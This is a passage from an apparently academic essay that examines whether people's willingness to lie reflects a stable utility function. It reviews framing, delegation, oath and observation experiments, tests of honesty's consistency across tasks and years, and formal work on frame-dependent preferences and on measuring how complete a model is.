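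People's honesty varied greatly with how they instructed the program. One group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report after a 2. Another chose examples for the program to learn from. A third set a goal on a scale that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. About 95% of people were honest when they made the reports themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules and only 12 to 16% when they set a goal.

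A person who turns a dial towards profit may expect the program to lie, but she never has to spell out the lie, as she would by writing "if the die shows 2, report 6". She can therefore more easily think of her instruction as a preference about money, or hope that the program will carry it out honestly.

Reputation is a less convincing explanation for the difference between rules and goals, because the researchers could see both kinds of instruction. They might still judge a person less harshly for giving a vague instruction, because the person's intention is less clear. People may also infer from a scale with profit at one end that choosing profit is acceptable. Researchers could test for this kind of information leakage by asking people with no money at stake what they think the experimenter expects.

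The results fit a stable lying cost that depends on what the person herself does. They are hard to reconcile with a cost that depends only on whether a false report brings in money. If she minds stating a falsehood more than causing one, the same utility function can rank writing a rule and setting a goal differently.

### Changes of wording and changes of act

On the life-expectancy question in Zeif and Yechiam's sixth study, telling people the rules explicitly affected cheating more than changing the frame did. Some participants read only that the experiment measured their ability to solve problems independently. Others read that they must not use online resources or leave the experiment's window. The ban reduced search-engine answers from 23.2% to 9.7%, while the gain and loss frames differed by half a percentage point.

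Part of this reduction came from people understanding the rule better. Of those who read the explicit ban, 86% later recognised that they weren't allowed to search, compared with 60% of the others. Someone who doesn't know about a rule isn't cheating when she breaks it. The instruction changed what people believed they were doing, so it could change a person's behaviour without changing her values.

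The other results can be sorted in the same way, by asking what changed besides the words:

| What the researchers changed | What else differs | Effect on dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus became a deduction, on a screen | Nothing about the payments or the act | Close to zero across seven studies |
| People received cash before reporting | They hold the money and may have to hand it back | Large increases in some experiments, a decrease in another |
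| People thought about their profession | Which norms and colleagues come to mind | An increase in one bank, no clear effect in others |
| People took an oath | A lie now breaks a promise | A reduction with 10 of 21 oaths |
| The researcher could see the true outcome | Someone else can recognise a lie | A reduction |
| People set a goal for a machine | They no longer specify the false report | A very large increase |

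The strongest evidence for large effects is in the last three rows, where the researchers changed the act, who was responsible for it, or who could recognise the lie. The evidence on oaths comes from the largest sample. The delegation result appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, but other teams still need to repeat it. Changing who benefits also belongs with these cases. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) reports more dishonesty when charity costs the participant nothing, and a person who cares about the charity has a reason to lie that she wouldn't otherwise have.

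Pure framing effects on cheating are small or absent in the best evidence so far. Framing does matter in some other decisions, such as the disease problem, where wording reliably changes people's choices. Cheating may be different because people already know what honesty requires. Someone who has rolled a 2 knows which report is true, however the instructions are worded. In the disease problem, people choose between two unfamiliar health programmes, so they may rely much more on how the programmes are described.

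Sorting results like this can become circular. A defender of stable preferences can count handing back €24 as a different act from not claiming it, but might not have said so if the experiment in Dijon had found no effect. To avoid this, researchers could classify a change before they know how much it affects cheating, by showing both versions of the experiment to people who won't take part and asking whether a lie would be the same act in each.

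## Is the same person equally honest across tasks and years?

A utility function describes one person, but most experiments on honesty measure groups. To find out whether each person is consistent, researchers have to test the same people more than once.

Honesty can be stable in rank or in level. If rank is stable, the same people are always the more honest ones. If level is stable, each person's lying cost stays the same. Suppose three women can each lie for $5, and the deduction wording halves everyone's lying cost:

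| | Lying cost, bonus wording | Choice | Lying cost, deduction wording | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2 | Lies | $1 | Lies |
| Bea | $6 | Tells the truth | $3 | Lies |
| Cleo | $12 | Tells the truth | $6 | Tells the truth |

The ranking is the same under both wordings, and the two sets of costs are perfectly correlated. But every cost has halved, and Bea now lies. Psychologists who study character mostly look for stable ranks, while the stable-cost view also requires stable levels. Evidence that some people are reliably more honest than others therefore supports that view only partly.

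A single choice shows only whether a person's lying cost is above or below the prize. Cleo tells the truth both times, even though her lying cost falls from $12 to $6, because both amounts are more than the prize. Consistent behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a person's lying cost is constant.

### Schoolchildren in the 1920s

The claim that honesty depends mainly on the situation goes back to Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave more than a thousand schoolchildren opportunities to copy, peek, steal, lie and fake their results. The tests took place at school, at home and at parties. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported that children were fairly consistent when they repeated the same test in the same situation. But the correlation between behaviour in two different situations was only about 0.2, so a child's behaviour in one accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared)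 of the variation in the other. Hartshorne and May concluded that there was no general trait of honesty.

Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Adaptive Liar* that Roger Burton reanalysed the same data in 1963 and drew a different conclusion, finding that a single common component accounted for more than a third of the variation. The two conclusions may be compatible. If six tests all correlate 0.2 with one another, their strongest common component accounts for exactly a third of the variation.

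Averages over many tests are also more reliable than single tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, a person's average on n tests and her average on another n tests have a correlation of

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the correlation between any two tests is 0.2, the correlation between total scores on two sets of ten tests is 0.71. A child's record over ten opportunities to cheat would then be a good guide to her record over the next ten, even though her behavior on one test would be a poor guide to her behavior on another. Some children may therefore cheat more than others in general, but a researcher who wants to predict whether a particular child will cheat on a particular test needs to know a lot about the test.

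### The same adults, up to three years apart

Hartshorne and May found higher correlations between tests with similar motives or settings. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, looked for consistency across similar situations. They measured dishonesty three times in a sample of 1,916 people, up to three years apart, using different tasks in which lying was rewarded but nobody could prove it. They also varied the size of the reward and whether it was money or getting out of tedious work.

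VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again* describes one task in which participants wrote down a number from 1 to 8, saw a random number on a screen, and said whether the two matched. They earned €2 for saying yes, and nobody checked. Honest people would report a match one time in eight on average.

Two rounds of the game can show whether the same people lie each time. Suppose 20% of people would lie in any given round if they had no match. Then 30% say yes in each round, whoever the liars are. What differs is how many people say yes twice, as the table shows alongside the same calculation for a coin flip:

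| Who would lie | Claim a match in both rounds | Claim to win both coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20% of people each time | 21% | 40% |
| A new random 20% each time | 9% | 36% |

The number game separates the two populations much better than the coin does, because honest people rarely match twice by luck but often win two coin flips.

Most real populations probably fall somewhere in between. Let w be the share who claim a win in each round, w₂ the share who claim one in both, and p the chance of an honest win. If honest people never claim a false loss, the share who would lie in both rounds exceeds what coincidence would produce by

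(w₂ − w²) / (1 − p)².

Suppose 15% of people claim a match in both rounds. The formula then puts the share who would lie both times about 8 percentage points above what coincidence would produce. Coincidence alone would produce 4% (20% of 20%), so the total is about 12%. This means about 59% of those who would lie in the first round would also lie in the second, compared with 10% of everyone else.

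Luck also makes ordinary correlations misleading. Even if the same 20% of people lied both times, the correlation between people's two reports would be only 0.58 in the number game and 0.17 with a coin. A researcher who saw the 0.17 might wrongly conclude that honesty depends almost entirely on the situation.

Thielmann and colleagues therefore developed a new statistical model to estimate how consistent the dishonesty behind the reports was, and found strong consistency in most cases. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone is about equally likely to lie and does so at random. It is also the best evidence that people's rank in honesty is fairly stable over years, at least in similar tasks.

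Consistent behaviour across years is weak evidence that a person's lying cost has stayed the same. If a person lies for €2 one year and for a larger sum two years later, her lying cost was below €2 the first time and below the larger sum the second, so it may have doubled in between. Many people may also have lying costs far below or far above the prizes in these experiments, so they would look consistent even if those costs changed.

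Thielmann deliberately chose situations with a similar structure. In Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, she says that earlier researchers found little consistency because they compared very different situations, and she warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another. VICE was less careful, telling readers that someone willing to jump a queue would also be willing to commit insider trading, although the experiments tested neither behaviour.

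A much smaller experiment at Saarland University compared more varied tasks. Sixty-three sports students looked for differences between pairs of pictures, threw at a target and did a strength test, and could exaggerate their performance in all three. Half of the 80 picture pairs had no solution, so the researchers could count each student's false claims, though some students may honestly have thought they saw a difference. How much a student exaggerated was relatively stable across the tasks, but with only 63 people, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction.

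### What personality predicts

If people keep the same rank in honesty across tasks and years, some separately measured trait should predict that rank. The best-established predictor is honesty-humility, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire about fairness, sincerity, greed and modesty. Thielmann and colleagues found that honesty-humility and the "dark factor" were each related to how dishonest people were and to how consistently they behaved. The dark factor is a general tendency to put one's own interests first whatever the harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

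In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues reanalysed many earlier experiments to estimate how strongly honesty-humility is linked to lying. Each unit increase in honesty-humility multiplied the odds of lying by 0.53. If someone has a 30% chance of lying, a person one unit higher on the scale has a chance of about 19%. That difference is substantial, but it leaves a great deal of uncertainty about whether either person will lie.

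Honesty-humility still predicts honesty when someone else gets the money. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a lie benefited the liar, a stranger with an average income or a stranger below the poverty line. People high in the trait lied less in all three cases. Yet in most studies of lies that help others, even they sometimes lie. People may stay more or less honest relative to others while their own willingness to lie changes.

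Levels of dishonesty also shift when people repeat a task. In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, participants played a mind game before and after a task meant to induce a particular mindset. Dishonesty rose markedly the second time, whichever task they had done in between. The returning students in Zurich also claimed more than they had on their first visit. If everyone in such a group became a little more willing to lie, their ranking would stay the same, so a test of rank stability would not detect the change.

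### Honest at work and dishonest at home

How people rank in honesty may change more from one area of life to another. Garcia-Rada and colleagues surveyed 1,079 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States about 56 dishonest acts. The acts came from eight areas: work, government, business, romantic relationships, friendships, religion, dealings with strangers and education. Participants said, for example, how likely they were to put false qualifications on a résumé, or to lie when a partner asked if they were attracted to someone else.

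Someone's willingness to lie about one thing at work predicted her other answers about work better than it predicted her answers about friends or romance. Differences between countries also depended on the area of life, so one country could look more honest than another in business but less honest in education.

Survey participants said what they would do, and nobody gained or lost money by answering. They also had to imagine themselves in situations that didn't apply to them, so their answers may reflect how they see themselves more than how they behave. An independent repeat would be useful because Dan Ariely is one of the seven authors, and there have been problems with other data he has published.

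Even if people behave as they reported in the survey, their utility functions may be stable. A lie to a partner can hurt someone the liar loves, while a lie on a tax return costs each other taxpayer almost nothing. A woman who lies to the tax office but never to her husband may care about who gets hurt. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use a die-roll experiment to measure a person's aversion to lying and predict whether she will deceive her husband.

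Narrow measures of honesty may predict lying better. Garcia-Rada and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which Dogan and colleagues repeated the experiment where students announced a company's earnings. Questions about honesty in that kind of situation predicted lying much better than general measures such as honesty-humility.

### Wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest

A person's honesty rank can change between tasks even if her preferences don't. Suppose Dana has a lying cost of $4 and doesn't care what anyone thinks of her. Eve has no lying cost but would lose the equivalent of $8 if everyone were certain she had lied. If a private lie carries a 25% probability of suspicion, it costs Dana $4 and Eve $2. If the researcher can see the truth, the same lie costs Dana $4 and Eve $8. So only Eve would lie for $3 in private, and only Dana would lie for $5 under observation. Someone who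 ranked them on a single scale of honesty would wrongly conclude that at least one of them had changed.

Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig (2024), in *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, developed a way to measure each person's two motives separately, with money at stake. Grundmann, Spantig and Schudy explain in *Heterogeneity in Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling* that the method uses people's intentions to be honest and to be seen as honest, not their actual reports, which stay private. This matters because a researcher who checked Eve's reports would give her a reason to tell the truth and could then mistake her for someone who dislikes lying.

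Schudy and colleagues found systematic differences between people and sorted them into types. Two motives that can each be strong or weak give four basic combinations, and Dana and Eve represent two of them. The mix of types was fairly similar across samples, but this again shows stability in groups and doesn't show that a particular person stays the same type.

More importantly, the measure predicted what people did in other common experiments on honesty. If the stable-cost view is right, a cost measured in one task should help explain the same person's choices in another. If the measure had predicted nothing outside its own task, there would be little reason to treat the two motives as part of a person's utility function. But a measure can predict behavior across tasks even when the costs differ between them. For example, a measure taken under the bonus wording would perfectly predict the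 order of Ana, Bea and Cleo under the deduction wording, while overstating each woman's cost by a factor of two.

An earlier experiment, *Honest Lies*, suggests that many people resemble Eve. Participants predicted a die roll, then reported the result themselves, and earned more if the prediction was accurate. Someone planning to cheat could have made a very confident prediction and then reported that it had come true. Few did this, although many clearly cheated when they reported the roll. The experimenters estimated that 95% were willing to give up money to look honest, but only 44% showed a preference for being honest. So at least half of the participants cared about looking honest without showing any sign that they minded lying. Such people could behave very differently in private and in public without any change in their preferences.

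Schudy and colleagues also designed a two-minute survey that roughly measures both motives and predicts behaviour in a typical reporting task. In 2023, 2,300 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a long-running household survey, answered it by saying how they would react in two hypothetical scenarios, according to SOEP's *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*. If the same people answer again in a few years, researchers could see whether those who mainly wanted to look honest still do.

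### How much room is left for context

Stable differences between people can coexist with very large effects of context. If the groups in the delegation experiments were otherwise alike, roughly 80% of people would have been honest when they reported die rolls themselves but not when they set a goal for a machine. Even so, the ranking of people from most to least honest could have been the same in both settings.

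Context can change how people rank in honesty, too. In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, which tested 114 people, personality predicted cheating differently in situations that encouraged it than in situations that discouraged it. The ranking can also depend on the purpose of the lie. According to *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, people high in honesty-humility over-reported an outcome that gave them and another player equal amounts. They may dislike unfairness more than lying, which is a reason to be careful about calling them more honest, though the full pattern of results did not replicate in every sample.

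Walter Mischel and his colleagues proposed that the stable part of a person's behavior is often a pattern, in which the person reliably does one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another. A man might always tell the truth to friends and always exaggerate at job interviews. His average honesty would be a poor predictor of his behavior in either setting, but anyone who knew the pattern could predict it well. Shalvi and colleagues discuss a related theory in which people have stable tendencies but adjust their honesty to their goals, so a generally honest person might lie when a relationship is at risk.

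Framing could affect individuals without changing the average, because a deduction might make some people lie more and others less. Opposite reactions to a larger prize may cancel out in the same way. Testing each person once under each wording can't show whether this happens. If 30% of people tell the truth under one wording and lie under the other, but 30% also switch when they face the same wording twice, the switching is no evidence that the wording affected anyone. Researchers would need to repeat each wording with the same people, offering several payments for lying each time, to see whether a person's lying cost varies more between wordings than within one.

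## Can a utility function that includes the frame be tested?

Suppose a woman can get $10 by lying or $5 by telling the truth, and repeated tests show that she lies to avoid a $5 deduction but not to earn a $5 bonus. If an outcome consists only of the payment and whether she lied, no function u(outcome) fits her choices. An economist can fix this by using u(outcome, frame), which can give a dishonest $10 less utility than an honest $5 under the bonus wording and more under the deduction wording. Her choices now maximise utility, but only because the economist wrote the function after seeing them.

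The same trick works for anybody. In the comments on Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, one reader pointed out that any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does at each moment and 0 to everything else. Readers objected that utility belongs to outcomes rather than decisions, and that the construction seemed too simple to be useful. It is useless for prediction, since we have to know what the person will do before we can write the function.

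Ordinary utility functions can have this problem too. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, recalls that some economists refused to let preferences change because a theorist could then explain anything by saying that tastes had changed. He replies that a complicated enough set of fixed preferences can also rationalise any sequence of choices afterwards. Adding the season to a utility function to explain why someone buys winter boots in January and ice cream in July is uncontroversial, because the season also predicts what she will do about coats, heating and swimming. A frame belongs in the function if it, too, predicts choices other than the ones it was added to explain.

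### What different assumptions rule out

We can count how much a frame-dependent function allows. Say the woman faces the coin at five prizes, from $1 to $5, under both wordings. She makes ten choices between lying and telling the truth, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Ignore exact ties, and assume that she lies whenever the prize exceeds her lying cost:

| Assumption | Patterns it allows |
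|---|---|
| Any utility for any choice under any wording | 1,024 |
| One fixed lying cost for each wording | 36 |
| The same, and the deduction wording never raises the cost | 21 |
| One fixed lying cost for both wordings | 6 |

If a participant has a fixed cost of lying within a wording, her choices can follow six patterns, because she can start lying at any of the five prizes or never lie. If she has a separate cost for each of the two wordings, 36 patterns are possible across both. So u(outcome, frame) can be tested if we put limits on it. For example, if she lies to avoid losing $2 but not to avoid losing $4, her choices contradict three of the four assumptions.

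Loss aversion allows an even stricter test, because it predicts how much the wording should matter. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, the share of people who lie to avoid losing $2 should equal the share who lie to gain $2λ. Researchers could estimate λ by finding the gain that produces as much lying as a $2 loss, then check whether the same λ holds for $5. A model with a separate lying cost for every wording and prize could not be tested this way.

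Some economists have written down such limits for frames in general. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) treats a frame as a set of highlighted options, as in an advertisement. Its main axiom is that a person's choice should stay the same when options she wasn't choosing stop being highlighted. In one small case, only 6 of 16 possible patterns of choice satisfy the axiom.

### When is a differently worded outcome a different outcome?

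John Broome's rule that an option's description can include its context also needs a limit. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the Alps, he climbs, because staying at home would be cowardly.

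Maurice's preferences go in a circle unless staying at home after refusing the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Under Broome's condition, these are different outcomes only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. Avoiding cowardice may be a good reason to care, but the colour of a brochure is not, so a man whose preferences went in a circle because of the brochure's colour would be inconsistent.

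"Lied to avoid a deduction" seems to fail this condition when the deduction is only a number on a screen. The woman makes the same false statement in both versions, costs the experimenter the same $5 and leaves with the same $10. A defender could make a better case from the honest outcome. If she tells the truth in the deduction version, she sees $5 disappear, which may feel worse than not winning it. That feeling is a reason to avoid the outcome, and a stronger one if she has to hand back real cash.

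I don't think this argument is worthless, but it lets in a lot.

If two outcomes counted as different whenever the wording made someone feel worse, almost any framing effect could meet Broome's condition. The condition also depends on what it is rational to prefer, which an experiment can't settle alone. But an experiment could check whether the woman herself treats the outcomes as different. A computer could flip the coin and report the result, so that nobody can lie, and the experimenter could ask whether she would give up a few cents to have a losing flip mean a missed bonus instead of a deduction. If she wouldn't, it is hard to argue that the deduction makes getting $5 for an honest report much worse for her.

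Economists who model frames need to make a similar judgement. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define a frame as information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A matchmaker who picks different men for two women is not showing a framing effect, because the matches are different outcomes. In a companion chapter, *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant add that a person's perception of an object need not be objective, so we may not be able to tell from a list of payments what she thinks she is choosing between.

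### Rankings that survive every frame

Salant and Rubinstein write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of available options and f is the frame. They ask when the choices would look like ordinary choice to an observer who ignores the frames.

Take a woman who has rolled a 2 on a die that pays its face in dollars. She considers reporting 2, 5 or 6. Under the bonus wording she ranks them 2, 5, 6, from best to worst. Under the deduction wording she ranks them 5, 6, 2. Her choices are:

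| Reports available | Choice under the bonus wording | Choice under the deduction wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 or 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 or 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 5 or 6 | 2 | 5 |

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose keeping only the rankings that no frame reverses. Roughly, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Here the only ranking left is 5 above 6, because she never reports a 6 when she could report a 5. She sometimes picks 2 over 5 and sometimes 5 over 2, so those two have no ranking, and neither do 2 and 6.

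The missing rankings are not ties, because if the truth tied with both lies, the lies would tie with each other, and she always prefers one of them. No three numbers can represent this ordering, because any number we gave the truth would put it above or below at least one of the lies. So she has a stable partial ranking of the three reports but no frame-independent utility function over them.

Under two conditions from Salant and Rubinstein, a person's choices look like picking unbeaten options from such a partial ranking. First, each frame must bring one complete ordering to mind. Second, if she picks x from each of two sets, possibly under different frames, she must also pick x from the two sets combined under some frame. The woman with the die meets both conditions. A complete ranking requires a stronger condition. If she sometimes picks x from a set that contains y, and sometimes picks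 y from a second set, she must sometimes pick x from the two sets combined. She fails this condition because she sometimes reports 6 when the alternative is 2, and sometimes reports 2 when the alternative is 5, but never reports 6 when all three are available.

Frames can also produce choices that no single ranking explains, even a partial one. Suppose she ranks the reports 2, 5, 6 from best to worst under the bonus wording and 6, 5, 2 under the deduction wording. With all three reports available, she picks 2 or 6 and never 5. Yet in pairs she sometimes picks 5 over 2 and sometimes 5 over 6. A partial ranking therefore can't place either report above 5, so it can't explain why she never picks 5 from the full set. Salant and Rubinstein's own example is a person who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one.

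Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, their ranking contains no cycles, and that no other standard for judging what is better for a person ranks more options without overruling her choices. They accept that it leaves some options unranked. Testing more wordings can remove rankings but never add any, so a researcher who tests enough of them may be left with little beyond "more money is better if honesty is the same". One way to recover rankings is to discard choices that people made by mistake, though someone then has to decide what counts as a mistake. If the woman had misread the deduction wording, we could drop that column of the table and recover the complete order 2, 5, 6.

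In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) start with the people in a group whose choices don't depend on the frame. Suppose that among people who lose a coin flip, 60% tell the truth under the bonus wording and 45% under the deduction wording. If the deduction wording never makes anyone more honest, 45% would tell the truth under both, 40% would lie under both, and 15% would switch. Of the 85% who choose consistently, 53% (45 out of 85) prefer honesty. Researchers can calculate these shares even if each person sees only one wording, provided they assign the wordings at random.

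If the deduction wording makes some people more honest and others less honest, the same figures imply only that between 53% and 100% of consistent people prefer honesty. To work out what the whole group prefers, researchers also need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. Goldin and Reck develop tools for studying this relationship and apply them to automatic enrolment in pension plans.

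In experiments on lying, this method would not distinguish a person who prefers honesty from one who never thinks of lying, because both tell the truth under either wording.

### Separating what people want from how they err

To decide which of the woman's choices was a mistake, we have to know what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer this from behaviour alone. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

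They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with

p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour, that produces π from that reward function. One such planner produces π whatever the rewards are. Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore could not rule out any reward function.

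All of these explanations fit a woman who tells the truth under the bonus wording and lies under the deduction wording:

| What she wants | How she turns it into choices |
|---|---|
| Honesty more than $5 | The deduction wording leads her astray |
| $5 more than honesty | The bonus wording leads her astray |
| Honesty under one wording and money under the other | She makes no errors |
| The opposite of what she does each time | She always picks what she wants least |
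| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule |

The third explanation is the frame-dependent utility function, for which Armstrong and Mindermann use a reward of 1 for what she does and 0 for everything else. The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of wants and planner. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "she wants whatever she does" adds almost nothing to that. Reversing both the wants and the planner also leaves the length about the same, so simplicity can't even distinguish a set of wants from its opposite.

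A realistic account probably needs a longer program. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why it seems to shift it more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account was very short.

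Asking the woman what she wants does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and we still need to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it truthfully.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers have to make "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One common assumption is that people choose better options more often but not always, with the probability of each option proportional to e raised to its value. If telling the truth is worth one unit more to the woman than lying, she tells the truth 73% of the time. This assumption allows for random mistakes but works poorly when errors all go in the same direction, as they would if the deduction wording misled people. Other researchers have therefore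 built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and estimated them together with preferences.

In one of their models, Salant and Rubinstein assume that a person considers only the first n options that come to mind and picks the one she likes best. If researchers know n, they can use her choices between pairs to recover both the order in which options come to mind and her order of preference. She picks whatever comes to mind first when n = 1 and what she prefers when n = 2. Someone who rolls a 2 might report it truthfully when only the truth occurs to her, but report a 6 when she considers both. Under this model, she prefers the lie and was honest only because she didn't think of it. The model can be tested, because her choices from larger sets must fit the same two orders. But it also assumes that choices made after considering more options reveal what she really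 prefers, and her behaviour can't prove that.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a model captures

Predicting what people do doesn't require separating their wants from their errors. Even so, a perfect model would get many individual choices wrong, because people who face the same choice do different things. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

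completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

A model that does no better than the naive rule scores 0%, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100%. A lookup table that predicts the average response to each question provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error.

They applied this to 179 students in Zurich who had put a cash value on 50 gambles. The naive rule, that people value a gamble at its average payoff, had a squared error of 103.81, and the lookup table had an error of 65.58. Expected utility reduced the error only to 99.67, so it was 11% complete. Cumulative prospect theory reduced it to 67.38, so it was 95% complete. Like the original prospect theory, it lets people give too much or too little weight to probabilities. Models of other behaviour were less complete. A leading model of how people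 play unfamiliar games was about 67% complete on two sets of games, and the best model of how people make up "random" coin flips was only 24% complete.

A high score may just mean that the model can fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test this by fitting models to random valuations of the gambles, requiring only that each value lie between the two prizes and that better gambles get higher values. Cumulative prospect theory was 71% complete on this invented data, compared with 95% on the real data. They define a model's restrictiveness as the average share of the naive rule's error that remains after fitting the invented data, which is 0.29 here. A model that fits everything scores 0, so restrictiveness measures how far the triviality argument applies to a given model. A simpler version of the theory, which keeps the probability weights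 but treats each extra franc as equally valuable, was slightly less complete on the real data, at 91%, but much more restrictive, at 0.49.

The parameters can rule out more than the formula does. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scored models on the 25 of these gambles that involved gains. Some versions used parameters fitted to the students' answers. Others used values drawn from ranges based on earlier research, mainly a review of 812 estimates from 166 papers, or drawn evenly from everything the theory allows. The naive rule here was the midpoint between the two prizes:

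| Model | Parameters fitted to these data | Parameters from earlier research | Any allowed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 97% | 64% | −50% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | −21% |
| Average payoff | 49% | No parameters | No parameters |

A negative score means the model did worse than guessing the midpoint. Prospect theory's formula alone therefore predicts very little, but with parameter values from earlier research it predicts fairly well, before anyone looks at the new data. On Einsiedler's scale of restrictiveness, from 0 to 1, the formula scores 0.14 alone and 0.96 with those values.

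Expected utility scores far higher here than the 11% it scored in 2019, partly because the midpoint is an easier rule to beat. Completeness also depends on whether a model has to predict the average answer or the whole range of answers. When Einsiedler tested predictions of the whole range, a single version of prospect theory for everyone was 29% complete, compared with 89% for a mixture of people with different parameters.

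Models that include context can do better. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on about 10,000 choices between gambles and found that the most accurate networks let a gamble's value depend on the other gamble on offer. The context here is the alternative, not the wording, so the result supports menu-dependence more than framing effects. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that in several other comparisons, economic models captured nearly all the predictable variation in the data, though more data might favour the machine-learning models.

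### Scoring models of lying

In related tests on lying, Abeler and colleagues checked whether a calibrated model could reproduce the main patterns in die-roll and coin-flip reports, and Schudy and colleagues checked whether motives measured in one task predicted choices in others. Neither result measures the share of the predictable variation in lying that a model captures.

Zeif and Yechiam's results allow a rough calculation. Their two experiments that asked whether an average was above 0.5 had three prizes and two wordings between them. That makes six groups of about 200 people, in which between 58.7% and 66.3% reported the profitable result. The table scores four models by their squared distance from the six percentages, first against a naive rule that everyone is honest (50% in every group) and then against a naive rule that all six groups share one rate:

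| Model | Numbers fitted | Completeness if the naive rule is honesty | Completeness if the naive rule is a shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all six groups | 1 | 96% | 0% |
| One rate for each prize | 3 | 97% | 29% |
| One rate for each wording | 2 | 99% | 71% |
| A separate rate for each group | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The same six percentages produce both the 96%, which could be used to defend a stable lying cost, and the 71%, which could be used to defend frame-dependent utility. The last model fits perfectly because it just repeats the data.

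The 71% is also less impressive than it looks, because there may be no real differences between the six groups for the wording to explain. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would make the rates vary with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, and the observed one is about 2.8. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a model to some of the data and scoring it on the rest, which requires many more people or many more choices from each person.

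A serious test of frame-dependent lying costs would use dozens of combinations of task, prize and wording. Researchers would estimate the costs from some combinations and publish predictions for the rest before collecting data on them. If including the wording made those predictions more accurate, it would belong in the utility function, just as the season belongs in a utility function for boots and ice cream.

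## What kind of quantity utility could be

If adding the wording to a utility function improves its predictions, economists have a reason to keep it there, but they still don't know what the numbers measure. Someone who calls utility quantifiable may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What it would mean for the woman with the coin |
|---|---|
| Options can be ranked | She prefers an honest $5 to a dishonest $10 |
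| Differences can be compared | Going from $0 to $5 matters more to her than going from $5 to $10 |
| Differences share a unit across situations | A lie costs her less under the deduction wording than under the bonus wording |
| Levels can be compared between people | An honest $5 leaves her better off than it leaves her brother |

We can detect a framing effect from rankings alone. If a participant reliably lies under one wording and not the other, her ranking has changed, whatever numbers we use to represent it. But to say that the deduction wording lowered her lying cost, we also need a unit that means the same thing under both wordings.

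### Consistent rankings

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether people rank generous and selfish outcomes consistently. They had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. Each student made 8 or 11 of these choices, which differed in the number of tokens and in what a token was worth to each person.

Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a person's choices imply that she likes A at least as much as B, she should never pick B when she could have had A with some of her budget left over. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth three points to her if she keeps it and one point to another student if she passes it on. She passes them all, so the other student gets 40 points and she gets none, although she could have had 42 points for herself and 26 for the other student. In the next problem the values are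 reversed and she keeps every token, so she gets 40 points and the other student gets none, although she could have had 26 points for herself and 42 for the other student. If she likes more points for either of them, her first choice implies that she prefers 40 points for the other student to 40 for herself, and her second implies the opposite, which violates GARP.

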